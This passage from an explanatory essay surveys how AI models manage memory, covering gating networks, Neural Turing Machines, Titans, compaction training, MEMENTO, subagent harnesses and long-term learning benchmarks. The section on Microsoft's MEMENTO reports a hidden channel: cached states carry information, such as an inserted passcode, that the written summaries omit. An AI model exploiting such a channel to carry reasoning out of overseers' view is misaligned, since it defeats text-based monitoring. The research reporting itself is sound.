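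The network has to learn from reward when to open each gate, which is hard because storing the 1 leads to reward only several symbols later. O'Reilly and Frank addressed this with a learning signal modelled on dopamine. Once a stored symbol has come to predict reward, the signal arrives as soon as the network stores it, strengthening the Go response that let it in.

The model learned the task about as well as an LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997 whose gating is also learned. So a network can manage a small memory without an inner manager or a programmer's list of what to keep, although the gates were built into the design.

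### The Neural Turing Machine

Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind took built-in memory further with the *Neural Turing Machine* (2014). They connected a neural network to a table of numbers which it could read from and write to. To write, the network first spreads its focus over the rows of the table, with weights w that add up to one. It then erases part of each row and adds something new:

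Mₜ(i) = Mₜ₋₁(i) · (1 − wₜ(i) eₜ) + wₜ(i) aₜ

Here M(i) is row i, e is how much to erase from each position in the row, and a is the new content. If w is 1 for a row and e is 1 at every position, the new content completely replaces the old. Newman found that a transformer's context lacks this operation.

All of these steps are smooth functions, so training can trace an error in the output back to the write that caused it and adjust how the network writes. This is probably the best argument for building memory into the architecture. Training can't trace errors this way through notes in a text file. It can reward the shop agent for fixing the double charge, but a single reward at the end of a long job gives very little information about which notes helped.

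In one test, the Neural Turing Machine had to copy sequences of random patterns. After training on sequences of up to 20 patterns, it could copy much longer ones with few errors, while an LSTM failed on sequences only slightly longer than 20. The smallest version had about 17,000 parameters. But the Neural Turing Machine was hard to train and had to process its input one step at a time. Transformers process all the tokens of a training text in parallel, and after 2017 they became the dominant architecture.

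### Titans and memory in changing weights

Interest in built-in memory has since returned, mostly because the KV cache grows with the context. *Titans* (2025), by Ali Behrouz, Peilin Zhong and Vahab Mirrokni of Google, combines ordinary attention over nearby text with a long-term memory for everything earlier. The memory is a small neural network that stores information by changing its weights while the model reads.

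For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v, as attention does. It then checks how well the memory M can already produce the value from the key, and changes M to reduce the error:

ℓ(M; xₜ) = ‖M(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Sₜ = ηₜ Sₜ₋₁ − θₜ ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ) Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ measures surprise. When the memory's answer is far off, the gradient is large and the memory changes a lot. The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ carries some of the earlier surprise forward, so the model also stores what follows a surprising event. The forgetting rate α sets how much of the existing memory is erased at each step, and α = 1 erases all of it. Training determines how η, θ and α vary with the text.

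Suppose the memory is a single number that starts at 0 and the value to store is 10, with θ = 0.25, α = 0.1 and η = 0. The first time the value appears, the error is 10, the gradient is −20 and the memory rises to 5. The second time, the gradient is −10, and the memory loses a tenth of what it holds, gains 2.5 and ends at 7. The third time, it reaches 7.8. Each repetition adds less because the value has become less surprising.

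The Google team trained Titans models of up to 760 million parameters. They did better at language modelling than transformers and recent recurrent designs of similar size, and could still find facts in texts of more than two million tokens. On BABILong, which scatters the facts needed to answer a question through very long texts, Titans beat GPT-4, a far larger model from 2023.

However, surprise is not the same as importance. The owner's rule about the live payments database is an ordinary sentence, while the random identifiers in a server log are almost impossible to predict. The model can learn to give useless surprises less weight, but only if its training contained similar ones. Zhoubian and colleagues list "delayed relevance" among the main risks of designs that write to memory in response to such signals. They also warn that memories updated by gradient descent can drift or become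 unstable.

### Choosing what to write by its use of distant context

A 2026 successor tries a different signal. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling*, start from an ordinary transformer and add a small set of temporary weights, which begin at zero for each new text. Their method, GDWM, splits the text into chunks of 1,024 tokens and scores each chunk by how much its tokens depend on distant context:

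Δₜ = |log P(xₜ | all earlier text) − log P(xₜ | the last 512 tokens)|

Suppose an order number first appeared 20,000 tokens ago. With the full text in view, the model gives the next digit a probability of 0.5, and with only the last 512 tokens it gives 0.05. The digit's score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, about 2.3. If the two probabilities were equal, the score would be zero, however surprising the digit was. The method averages these scores over each chunk and spends more of its training steps on chunks with high averages. When it has enough steps, every chunk gets at least one. The longest texts tested have 32 chunks, so a budget of eight steps reaches only the eight chunks with the highest averages.

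Mei and colleagues tested it on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On six long-document tasks, the largest model averaged 33.4 when it only read the text. Thirty-two updates on randomly chosen parts raised the average to 42.2. Choosing what to store gave almost the same result, 41.9, with eight gated updates.

Gating's advantage over random selection shrank in larger models. With 32 updates each, gating did better by 6.2% in the smallest model, 4.1% in the middle one and 2.4% in the largest. The scaling view would predict this decline, but three small models from one family are too few to extrapolate from. Even in the largest model, the updates themselves improved results a lot over plain reading.

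GDWM also keeps the whole KV cache, and its texts had at most 32,000 tokens. It shows that temporary weights can help a transformer use what is already in its context, but not that they can replace the context, as the shop agent would need them to do once its job no longer fit in the window.

NVIDIA reports a test that comes closer to this. TTT-E2E, a method that keeps training a model on the text it is reading, was the only method in the comparison whose accuracy and speed both scaled well as the context grew. The researchers saw no sign of the trend levelling off. Its models had 3 billion parameters, several times as many as the largest Titans model but still few by current standards.

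A simpler kind of built-in memory has already reached larger models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) has 48 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Three quarters of its attention layers keep a fixed-size memory instead of a growing cache. Before writing a new value under a key, these layers subtract what the memory currently returns for that key. If the old and new versions of the payment function had the same key, the new one would replace the old. Real keys overlap, so a write can damage other entries. Zhoubian and colleagues list this interference as a risk, along with the loss of detail from compression. Moonshot kept ordinary attention in the remaining quarter of the layers, where the model can still look up exact tokens.

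### Gating in an ordinary transformer

The most direct challenge to the case for a separate mechanism is *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory Tasks* (2024), by Aaron Traylor, Jack Merullo, Michael Frank and Ellie Pavlick. They wanted to know how a transformer would solve the kind of task that had led researchers to put gates into their models. Frank had co-developed the 2006 gating model.

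Researchers trained a small transformer that had attention layers and little else. Each input item contained an instruction to store or ignore, the name of a memory slot, and a symbol. The transformer had to say whether the symbol matched the one last stored in that slot. For example, if it had stored a triangle in slot 1 and then received a square for slot 1 with the instruction to ignore it, it had to answer "different" and keep comparing later slot 1 symbols with the triangle.

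Traylor and colleagues then examined the network and found that training had produced two functions nobody had designed into it. The keys marked which items counted as stored, as an input gate would, and the queries picked out the right slot, as an output gate would.

A general architecture can learn gating from a task that rewards it, so gating does not always need a dedicated part. Supporters of built-in memory can reply that attention is itself a memory mechanism, and that its keys and queries were well suited to becoming a gate through training. Newman had already described attention as the built-in solution for short-term memory.

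The learned gate also does less than the one in the 2006 model, because the ignored square stays in the KV cache. That works while everything fits in the context, but a system that runs out of room has to discard something.

The task also made the decision easy, because every item was labeled as one to store or not. A server log has no such labels, so the shop agent has to work out which two lines out of thousands will matter, often before it knows what caused the fault.

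## The case that managing memory is a skill models must be taught

A third view, between the first two, is that an ordinary transformer can manage its own memory without any new component, as long as it has a few simple tools and is trained to use them. The shop agent would need a file to write in, a way to search text that has left the window, and practice at recognising findings worth saving, such as the one about the cache.

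Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, argued for a version of this view in 2025. He thought a bare transformer probably wouldn't reach general intelligence, mainly because adding external memory was much easier than doing without it. But he expected agents built on transformers to get there without a breakthrough. He thought two gaps explained most of the weaknesses that language models don't share with people. Models lacked episodic memory, which is memory for particular events, and they had only begun to learn to manage a complex train of thought.

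Herd expected add-on memory to fill the first gap and training to fill the second. Add-on memory included searchable stores, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on selected examples) and better control of the context. On training, he pointed out that people prepare for long tasks by learning a few general habits, not by practising on longer and longer tasks. For example, they check whether a step is finished and go back to the plan when they lose their place. The reasoning models of early 2025 had mastered such habits only in fields like mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. So Herd's argument holds only if most kinds of work can be turned into checkable training tasks, or if habits learned in one kind of work carry over to others.

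### From instructions to training

Early systems relied on instructions alone. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) borrowed an idea from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data to and from the disk. The model's context window held fixed instructions, a block of notes that the model could edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the window was about 70% full, the software inserted a warning, and the model could select information to save. When the window was full, the software replaced about half of the messages with a summary and kept the originals in a database that the model could search.

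In one test, models had to answer a question about an earlier conversation. GPT-4 got 32.1% right with only a summary of the conversations and 92.5% with MemGPT, which let it search the full text. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 38.7% to 66.9%. Access to the full text gave MemGPT an advantage over the summary. Both models had the same tools, but GPT-4 gained about twice as much from them, so some of the skill of managing memory seems to come with general ability.

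*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) leaves much more to the model. (The first author is the Alex Zhang who expects scaffolds to become part of language models.) Its software keeps the user's text out of the context window by storing it as a variable in a Python session, and shows the model only the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to search the text, split it and call fresh copies of a model on the pieces. The results go into other variables, and only a short extract of anything the code prints enters the context. The shop agent could use this to have a copy label every entry in the server log as a first charge or a retry, and then count the labels.

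The OOLONG benchmark tests this kind of work with questions that require a model to classify nearly every line of a long text and combine the results. The recursive method raised GPT-5's score from 44% to 56%, and from 0.1% to 58% on a harder version about pairs of lines. Compaction barely helped on either version because the questions depend on almost every detail. For questions that depend on only a few documents out of a thousand, moving the text into a file accounted for most of the improvement. An ordinary coding agent's score rose from 0% to 94% that way, slightly above the recursive method's 91.3%.

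A model that writes its own memory program may do it well on one run and badly on the next. *LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) therefore moves much of the work back into the harness. The harness summarises old messages automatically, keeps the originals, and attaches identifiers to each summary so that the agent can find the originals. To label every line in a file, the model makes one request and the harness runs the loop. With Claude Opus 4.6 in both systems, the LCM agent beat Claude Code on an OOLONG test at every length from 32,000 to one million tokens. This suggests that a harness can take over part of the skill, although the test covered one type of task and Ehrlich and Blackman work for the company that makes the agent. The model still has to write good summaries and identify when it needs an original.

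Meanwhile, companies had started to train models for compaction. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model sometimes worked on one task for more than 24 hours in internal tests. The harness still triggers compaction, and the training is meant to help the model preserve what matters. The new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73.7% for its predecessor, but the new model also used a higher reasoning setting, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of training for compaction.

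OpenAI did not describe the training method, but in March 2026 Cursor described how it trains its Composer model to summarise its own context. In *Training Composer for longer horizons*, Cassano and Rush explain that Cursor applies the final reward for a task to every token the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out something essential and the task fails, the model becomes less likely to write summaries like it. One reward is weak evidence about the quality of any single summary, but the rewards from many runs were evidently enough to teach the model to summarise.

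Cursor compared Composer's summaries with those produced using a carefully written prompt, thousands of tokens long, that listed what a summary should preserve. Training had replaced most of these instructions for Composer, whose own prompt said little more than to summarise the conversation. Its summaries averaged about 1,000 tokens, while those from the longer prompt averaged more than 5,000, and compaction caused half as many errors on Cursor's own benchmark.

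In September 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra less reliant on summaries, which can lose more detail with each compaction. Astra can instead keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for anything missing from the notes. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks. If the shop agent left the rule about the live database out of its notes, it could still find the rule in an earlier window, but only if it searched for it.

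| System | What the software does | What it leaves to the model | Training for this |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGPT | Warns the model, removes old messages and stores them | What to save, edit and look up | None |
| Recursive Language Models | Holds the text outside the window and runs the model's code | How to search, divide and delegate | None for the large models; fine-tuning for a small one |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Starts compaction near the limit | What to preserve | Yes |
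| GPT-6 Astra | Keeps earlier windows searchable | What to note and when to search | Not stated |

### MEMENTO and the hidden channel

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, taught models to compress their own reasoning while they work on an answer. The method, from Microsoft, has four steps that repeat until the model finishes:

1. The model reasons through one part of the problem and marks the end of that block.
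2. It writes a "memento", a terse summary of the formulas, values and decisions that it may need later.
3. The software deletes the block from the KV cache but keeps the memento.
4. The model begins the next block. It can now see only the problem, its mementos and the current block.

In the training data, blocks of reasoning averaged about 1,150 tokens, and the mementos summarizing them averaged 194. At the end of the tenth block, a model that kept everything would hold about 11,500 tokens of reasoning. A model using mementos would hold nine summaries and one block, or about 2,900 tokens.

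The Microsoft team built its training data from 228,000 existing pieces of reasoning. A language model scored each gap between sentences as a possible place to end a block, an algorithm chose the boundaries, and the model wrote a memento for each block. A language model acting as a judge then checked the mementos and gave feedback. Only 28% of the first drafts passed, and those that failed often left out a formula or an intermediate value. Revising them with the feedback raised the pass rate to 92%. The mementos were written by a model from the GPT-5 family, so even a strong model needed help to write summaries that another model could continue from.

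Kontonis and colleagues fine-tuned the models in two stages. The models first learned to write blocks and mementos with everything visible, then practised with the finished blocks hidden. The researchers also fine-tuned control models on the same reasoning without mementos, to separate the effect of hiding the blocks from that of the extra training. The table gives average accuracy across five groups of mathematics, science and programming tests, and memory figures for competition mathematics.

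| Qwen3 model | Measure | Original | Control | MEMENTO | MEMENTO with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Accuracy | 69.2% | 66.3% | 63.0% | 67.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | Peak KV cache | 2.71 GB | 2.82 GB | 1.08 GB | 1.48 GB |
| 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | 74.7% | 72.9% | 71.2% | Not tested |
| 32 billion parameters | Peak KV cache | 3.67 GB | 4.51 GB | 1.74 GB | Not tested |

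The method cut peak memory by more than half and lowered accuracy by 6.3 points in the smaller model and 3.5 in the larger one, which has 32 billion parameters. About half of each loss also appeared in the control models, so hiding the blocks accounts for only the rest, roughly 3.3 and 1.7 points. The smaller loss in the larger model fits the scaling view, but two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

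Given 64 attempts at each problem, the models solved nearly as many as the originals, so they had mostly lost consistency rather than ability. Reinforcement learning then restored most of the performance the smaller model had lost. But the training rewarded only correct answers, so the model started writing fewer, longer blocks, which used more memory. The team had to cap each block at 7,000 tokens.

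Mementos also carry information that their text leaves out, because a model computes their KV cache entries while it can still see the block. Kontonis and colleagues tested this by keeping the text of each memento but recomputing its entries with the block hidden. The smaller model's accuracy on 30 competition problems from 2024 fell from 66.1% to 50.8%.

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a random five-digit passcode into a block. The passcode didn't appear in the memento's text, but a small network trained to read the memento's cache entries recovered the digits with 60 to 70% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The next memento also carried traces of the passcode, even though the model wrote it after the software had deleted the block.

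Ordinary compaction restarts from text and loses this channel. The result gives some support to building memory into the architecture, because good notes alone did not preserve everything useful. But the drop may exaggerate how much the channel matters. The model learned to write mementos with the channel available, so its training did less to make it put everything into words. A model trained to restart from text, as Composer was, might learn to write fuller summaries.

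### Sandlund's small model with 8,000 tokens per agent

Sandlund (2026), in *Trained Agentic Context Management*, tried to leave as many decisions as possible to the model. The harness has only two tools. One reads a chosen range of tokens from a document, and the other starts a fresh copy of the model, called a subagent, with any instruction the model writes. Each agent has 8,000 tokens for its instructions, reading and reasoning. Sandlund fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on synthetic examples that showed three ways of dividing a document:

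- **Splitting.** If the order of the text doesn't matter, as when counting failed payments in a log, an agent gives each half of its range to a subagent. The subagents do the same until the pieces are short enough to read, and the agents above them add up the counts.
- **Passing along.** If order matters, as when working out an account balance, an agent reads one stretch, updates the result and passes it to a new agent along with the rest of the document.
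- **Handling boundaries.** If an item runs past the end of an agent's range, the agent where it starts reads another 200 tokens at a time until it has the whole item.

The difficult part is deciding what subagents should report. One training question was how many sections had more sentences with names than without. A section can be split among several subagents, so a yes or no from each would not be enough. Each subagent has to return both counts for every section it reads, and the first agent has to work this out before it delegates.

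Sandlund tested the model on OOLONG and on RULER, an older benchmark whose tasks include finding planted facts, tracking variables and counting words. GPT-5.4 read each document whole, with a context window of one million tokens.

| Document length in tokens | OOLONG: small model | OOLONG: GPT-5.4 | RULER: small model | RULER: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60.6% | 71.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
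| 20,000 | 54.0% | 66.6% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| 40,000 | 53.5% | 60.0% | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| 80,000 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| 160,000 | 46.4% | 55.6% | 86.8% | 92.9% |
| 320,000 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 85.8% | 95.4% |

Sandlund concludes that the small model matches GPT-5.4 on OOLONG once documents exceed 40,000 tokens. That is fair for 80,000 and 320,000 tokens, but at 160,000 the small model is 9.2 points behind. There were only 30 OOLONG questions at each length. If every answer were either right or wrong, each score would have a standard error of about nine points, so the two models could be equal or the small model could be moderately worse. On RULER, with 65 questions at each length, GPT-5.4 stays well ahead on longer documents. The small model found every planted fact, but its score for identifying the most common words fell from 100% to 18% because the way it combined counts lost information.

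Comparing the model with itself before fine-tuning is a better test of the training. The original model scored 38.8% on OOLONG when it read a 40,000-token document whole, compared with 53.5% after training with the tools. At 20,000 tokens there was little difference. The training documents had at most about 14,000 tokens, so the model also applied what it had learned to documents more than twenty times as long.

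### Untrained models and failed reinforcement learning

Without training, larger models used Sandlund's tools badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 sometimes tried to read a whole document that couldn't fit in the window, or gave a subagent the exact question they had received. Claude Opus 4.6 did somewhat better because it divided the document to stay within the limit. But it created so many subagents that it used up $300 on a 100-question test, and it still overcounted.

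*MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, November 2026), a Columbia University study, found something similar with notes. It is a different paper from Microsoft's of the same name. The agent in the study searches a book to answer questions about it and can write notes that are kept when its context resets. GPT-5.5 never wrote a note in 337 test questions, even though its instructions described the tool. Training Qwen3-8B to take notes raised its accuracy from 36.9% to 67.8%, with no more than 20,000 tokens in its context window.

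The Columbia team takes this as a sign that managing context is not something that "emerges from scale". Its own results are less clear. GLM-5.3, a model about a hundred times larger, scored 69.3% with the same tools, although it almost never wrote notes that met the team's criteria. With the whole book in its context window, it scored 74.3%. So the much larger model did slightly better without the skill than the small model did with it, at about nine times the cost. GPT-5.5 scored 13.1% with the tools, mostly because it gave answers in the wrong format. After the team corrected for that, it scored 57.1%, about the same as with the whole book in its context window.

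Reinforcement learning alone did not teach Qwen3-8B to take notes. Within about 20 training steps, the model had almost stopped compacting its context. Its accuracy still rose to 57.5%, so it must have become better at searching and answering. Fine-tuning it first on about 6,000 examples with notes added afterwards raised its accuracy after the same reinforcement learning to 66.3%. This makes sense because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already tries. If a model's notes are nearly always useless, it learns not to write them.

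Sandlund's difficulty was different. There, reinforcement learning came after fine-tuning, and the model drifted towards simpler strategies that lowered its scores. Sandlund suspects that the method needed more computing power and a better way to compare subagents. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, had more success by giving every agent its own reward:

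R = s + λ · c

Here, s is the agent's success at its own task, c is the average success of the subagents it started, and λ sets how much good delegation counts. With λ = 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has three of four subagents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. Because c is an average, an agent can't score higher just by starting more subagents.

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on crafting puzzles, in which making one item requires making others first. The model learned from puzzles of medium depth and then solved much harder ones. For these puzzles they set λ to zero, because the untrained model already solved some of them by delegating. Their result suggests that Sandlund's failure came from the setup Sandlund used rather than from a limit of reinforcement learning.

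Familiarity with the tools also seems to matter. GPT-5 could use the recursive method without special training, probably because it had learned so much about programming. Models could not draw on that experience in the same way with Sandlund's tools. The weaker Qwen3-8B struggled with the recursive method, but fine-tuning on only 1,000 examples from unrelated tasks improved its scores by a median of 28%. Since so little training was enough to improve its scores, the model probably already had most of the necessary skills and learned when to use them.

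### A separate competence or scaling by another name

The ability to manage memory can clearly be separate from other abilities. GPT-5.5 could answer difficult questions about books without writing a single note, while a much smaller model learned to write useful ones. *CompactionRL* (2026) describes training that rewards an agent's actions and summaries together. This training improved results on coding tests when the agent could compact its context, but the gains did not consistently carry over to work within a single context window. If the training had simply made the model better at programming, they should have carried over.

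But a separate skill doesn't need a separate mechanism or a special theory. Models also had to learn to follow instructions and to reason step by step, and developers now include both in general training. Sandlund expects memory management to become part of general training too, and describes the last decade of AI as one in which general models acquired a series of specific abilities from wider training. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab similarly hope that training models to work recursively will become "a new axis of scale".

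If scaling means only more parameters, more ordinary text and longer windows, these studies are evidence that it won't be enough, though weaker evidence than the Columbia team suggests. If scaling also includes more reinforcement learning on long tasks with memory tools, people on both sides would recommend much the same work, but they would still disagree about how much of it people have to design. In the successful cases, someone chose the tools, wrote or generated demonstrations, or decided how to reward each part of the task. Sutton's argument gives reason to expect that general training will eventually make most of those choices unnecessary.

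One way to test whether models must be taught to manage memory is to give each new model a memory tool it has never used and see whether it uses the tool well without demonstrations. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 mostly failed such tests. Claude Fable 5 made good use of its notes in Slay the Spire, but Anthropic may have trained it to use files this way, so we can't tell whether the skill came from that training or from general improvement.

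## The case that the missing ability is long-term learning

Other researchers think that models already have most of the working memory they need, at least for text, but lack a way to keep what they learn. Better compaction might help the shop agent finish its first repair, but it wouldn't make the agent any better at the second. People keep improving at a job for months, as Patel's video editors did.

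Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) quantify this view in *A Definition of AGI*. They divide what a well-educated adult can do into ten abilities. The division is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which kinds of test the same people tend to do well on. Each ability counts for up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

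| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

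### How the definition separates the two kinds of memory

The working memory tests each fit within one session. In a typical text question, the model starts with the list 10, 20, 30, adds 40 to the end and reverses the result. Other questions involve comparing two sequences of tones or following a film up to three hours long. GPT-5 scored 2 of 2 points for text, 1 of 4 for images and video, 1 of 2 for combining different types of input, and 0 of 2 for sound. All six points it lost were therefore on questions involving images, video or sound.

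Neither model earned a point for long-term storage. To test it, the evaluator presents some material, gives the model 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then opens a new session with external tools switched off. The model may have to reproduce a phone number, retell the plot of a 3,000-word story, apply a cipher when given its name, or keep using the Oxford comma without a reminder.

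A total score can hide a zero like this, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a form of "amnesia". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores with a geometric mean, so that strengths can't make up for a missing ability. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory storage would then score about zero instead of 90%. But the same method also weakens the claim that working memory is largely solved. The four parts of GPT-5's working memory score have an ordinary average of 43.8% but a geometric mean of 1.9%, because the model scored zero for sound.

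Full marks for text are also weak evidence that a model can manage its working memory. The questions test capacity and manipulation but hardly test control, because a model that reverses a list of four numbers has nothing to discard or fetch. Hendrycks and colleagues count the handling of long documents under reading rather than working memory. A model could therefore answer every text question correctly and still lose track of the owner's rule about the live database.

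### Khoja's diagnosis

Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, went on to co-write *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which assesses whether closing each gap would take ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" such as the first reasoning models of 2024, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained transformer. Khoja and Hiscott judge models' working memory for text to be comparable with people's, "if not far superior". Visual memory is weaker but improving. On MindCube, which tests a sense of location, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average. They expect ordinary engineering to close that gap.

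They think long-term storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough, and Khoja's estimate of a 50% chance of near-complete AGI by the end of 2028 depends on it. They suggest the solution might be lasting changes to a model's weights, and doubt that it will take a paradigm shift.

In the Sequoia Capital interview, Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed go further and argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old knowledge as it learns something new. Sutton calls this "totally curable" with methods he and Javed have developed. Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes another way for language models to retain new knowledge. If either method works in a frontier model, the zero in the table could quickly change.

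### Long contexts as a "capability contortion"

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortion" for using a strong ability to cover for a weak one. Their main example is the long context window, which lets a model reread a company's codebase for every job instead of learning it. They argue that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails once a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. They would prefer a separate module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a large model. They also count searching a database as a contortion, because it retrieves facts without giving the model a memory of its own experiences.

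Their point about scale is serious. If each of the shop agent's jobs produces three million tokens, twenty jobs in a month produce sixty million, enough to fill about sixty context windows. Amodei would reply that longer windows are an engineering problem, and a high running cost alone doesn't show that a system lacks an ability. But an agent that rereads sixty million tokens before each new job doesn't work the way an experienced employee does.

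So far, keeping experience in context has worked better than some alternatives. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents gained from earlier tasks, separately from how capable they already were. The agents often failed to reuse what they had learned, or relied too heavily on what they had just seen. Agents that kept their earlier experience in context outperformed agents with dedicated memory systems. This supports the claim that lasting learning is weak, but gives little support to the idea that adding a memory system will fix it. The memory systems tested, however, were not the continually updated weights that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind.

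### The rule against external tools

The zero for storage follows almost directly from the rules of the test. When a new session starts, the KV cache from the old one is gone, the weights are unchanged, and the model can't open a file, so it had nowhere to keep the phone number. Any model with fixed weights would score zero under these conditions, however intelligent it was.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a public dashboard that uses the definition to track progress, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guessed that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but would still fall short of 100%. That guess is sensible for the whole system, but a harness improves memory mostly through files and searches, which the storage test doesn't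 allow. Newer models may therefore be much better at remembering in practice and still score zero on that test.

Judging by their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues would probably defend the rule by saying that they want to measure the abilities themselves, and a system can solve many tasks by compensating for an ability it lacks. For the same reason, a psychologist testing someone's recall doesn't allow a notebook. They also think retrieval from a database is no substitute for an integrated memory. An experienced employee remembers a customer's quirk as soon as it becomes relevant, whereas an agent using a database first has to infer that there may be something to look up.

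This is a good reason to report storage separately, but a weaker reason to deny that a machine with files could have general intelligence, because the adult it has to match can use a notebook too. People also have a natural boundary between memory and notes, while engineers decide where to put that boundary in an AI system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the conditions for memory and tools are comparable in people and machines.

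The definition is less strict about such boundaries elsewhere. It awards three points for generating images and video, although its authors acknowledge that people often need tools to express a complicated picture. They also ran GPT-5 in a mode that lets it reason in writing before it answers. Written reasoning makes up for the limited number of steps a transformer can take in a single pass, so it could count as a contortion too.

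### A three-week project with notes

Suppose the shop owner gives the agent three weeks to move all payments to a new provider. The agent fills its context window dozens of times, and the harness shows the agent its notes at the start of each new window. In the first week, the agent finds that the provider rejects refunds that arrive less than a minute after the payment, and it writes this down. In the third week, it reads the note and adds a delay.

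This looks like long-term memory because far more than 48 hours have passed and the session is new. But the agent is still on the same task, and it is moving information out of its context window and fetching it back when needed, which is managing working memory. The file is the same in either case, so we can't tell which kind of memory this is from where the agent stores the note.

A better test is how the notes affect later work. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that can "remember and use" its history from one whose later behaviour improves because of feedback, as shown by comparison with suitable controls. An agent that reads "refunds finished, subscriptions next" and carries on is managing working memory, but it has learned something if its trouble with refunds makes it better at subscriptions than a copy without the notes. By this standard,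 a three-week project is mostly managed working memory, though the same notes can support long-term learning once they help with work the agent hasn't done before.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* comes close to testing this. A model plays an obscure card-based adventure game ten times, and only the last two attempts are scored. Each attempt is long enough to require several compactions, and the model can keep specific information across them only by taking notes. Epoch AI compares the results with those of runs that have only the two scored attempts. The difference, measured in objectives out of 21, shows how much the model gained from practice.

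Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported little evidence of learning. An outside audit that month found that the agents' notes contained unresolved contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI decided not to make the agents tidy their notes, since it considered tidying part of the skill it wanted to measure, and it has since seen more capable models take better notes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one version of the experiment, and other frontier models had gained two or three.

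These models learned from practice without any lasting change to their weights, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning needs a new kind of memory. The result fits better with the view that long-term learning depends partly on skill in managing notes. GPT-6 Astra also used this skill in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, when it chose which strategy notes to carry forward. But replaying the same game is a fairly easy form of transfer, and Epoch AI stopped running longer series of 18 attempts because the extra practice made little difference.

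Other evidence is less encouraging. *AhaBench* (2026) has agents try to work out a hidden story and varies their prior experience. Experience helped some models, most clearly Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 12.57 points higher with it. Hints improved every model's performance, but each model lost much of that improvement when the hints were removed, so the models had not learned enough to manage alone.

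### Amnesia and general intelligence

Cases of severe amnesia can help test whether general intelligence needs long-term learning. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison, whom researchers called H.M., could form almost no new lasting memories of facts or events. He could keep information in mind for about 30 seconds, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M*. Yet *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* gives his IQ as 116 at the age of 44 and 112 at 71 or 72, both above the average of 100.

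H.M. also had some problems with language, so his case isn't purely one of memory loss, but other patients show a similar pattern. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* describes seven people with damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. Their average IQ was 105, and they had difficulties only with memory. *Memory as Social Glue* describes K.C., a patient who kept his intellect, working memory and executive functions despite severe amnesia.

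On the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, someone who could store nothing new but was otherwise perfect would score 90% and fall short of general intelligence. It would be odd to say that the amnesic patient H.M. lacked general intelligence. The more natural conclusion is that a mind can reason well about whatever is in front of it without being able to learn anything lasting from it.

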